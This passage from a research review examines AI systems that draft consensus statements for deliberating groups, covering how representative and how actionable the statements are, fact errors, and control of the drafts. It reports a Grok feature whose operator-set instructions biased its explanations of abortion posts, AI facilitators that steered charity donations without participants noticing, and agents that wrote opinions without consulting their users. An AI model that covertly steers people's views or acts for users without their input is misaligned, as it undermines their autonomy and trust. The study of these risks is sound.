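Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for their users, who needn't be present. Like the previous system, it uses the Schulze method. Two language models rated how well each statement represented the agents' users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method scored highest for representativeness, but only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable.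 When the researchers just told a model to read the opinions and be specific, the scores for being actionable rose to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the resulting statement much less representative than the site's own, while the other rated it almost as representative. Being specific may therefore reduce representativeness less than Low and colleagues suggest.

Konya and colleagues likewise found that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones. Among the peacebuilders' messages to residents of the region, the call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the least support, although 84% of the least favourable group supported it. But discussion can make wording more precise. The Israeli Jews had said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people worried that this would also stop Palestinians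 from explaining it. In a meeting between the dialogues, Israeli and Palestinian facilitators agreed that "justifying" the attack meant claiming it was morally right, and that analysing its causes was acceptable.

A group can also publish more than one statement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a model writes a separate statement for each cluster of people, following instructions to take a single clear stance in great detail. These statements record what people think better than a single statement would, but a council that receives five still has to choose between them.

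### Getting the facts wrong

The Habermas Machine has no equivalent of Bench-Capon's rule that facts come before values. If participants believe something false about asylum seekers, the model may write it into the group's statement, and all five may endorse it.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check facts. They add that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that the system should be one part of a larger process that includes expert testimony. In their own assembly, members changed their views on prisons and asylum without hearing from any experts. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that an AI could use a balanced set of sources to answer participants' questions, or help participants challenge each other's claims. They warn that whoever chooses the sources could use them to silence minority views.

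### Who controls the drafts

A biased model could lead a group towards one position while appearing to summarise everyone's views. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the citizens' assembly by testing whether groups whose statements leaned towards one side moved further in that direction. They found no clear link, though their estimate doesn't rule out a small one. The shifts also don't follow a party line, since people became more favourable to both asylum seekers and national pride.

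This is reasonable evidence that the original system didn't push people much, but it doesn't show what would happen if its operator wanted to influence them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions that X gave the model. Their mathematical model and simulations show that such a bias can grow as people influence one another.

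A facilitator can steer a group without anyone intending it to. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that groups with one type of AI facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants probably would not have noticed the steering. Many said the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, although group members did not take more equal turns.

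Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run an AI mediator. They suggest showing participants how the reward model predicts they will vote, so that they can correct it. Few participants may do so, since only 8 of the 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one. Konya and colleagues instead relied on Israeli and Palestinian reviewers, who jointly checked the questions, the draft statements and the results, and the final vote involved no AI.

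A vote lets people reject a slanted statement, but they can choose only among the statements that were drafted. The Habermas Machine's designers took no special steps to make its 16 drafts cover the range of opinion in the group. Habermolt lets any agent add a statement if an important position seems to be missing. That spreads the drafting more widely, but the agents often write alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words.
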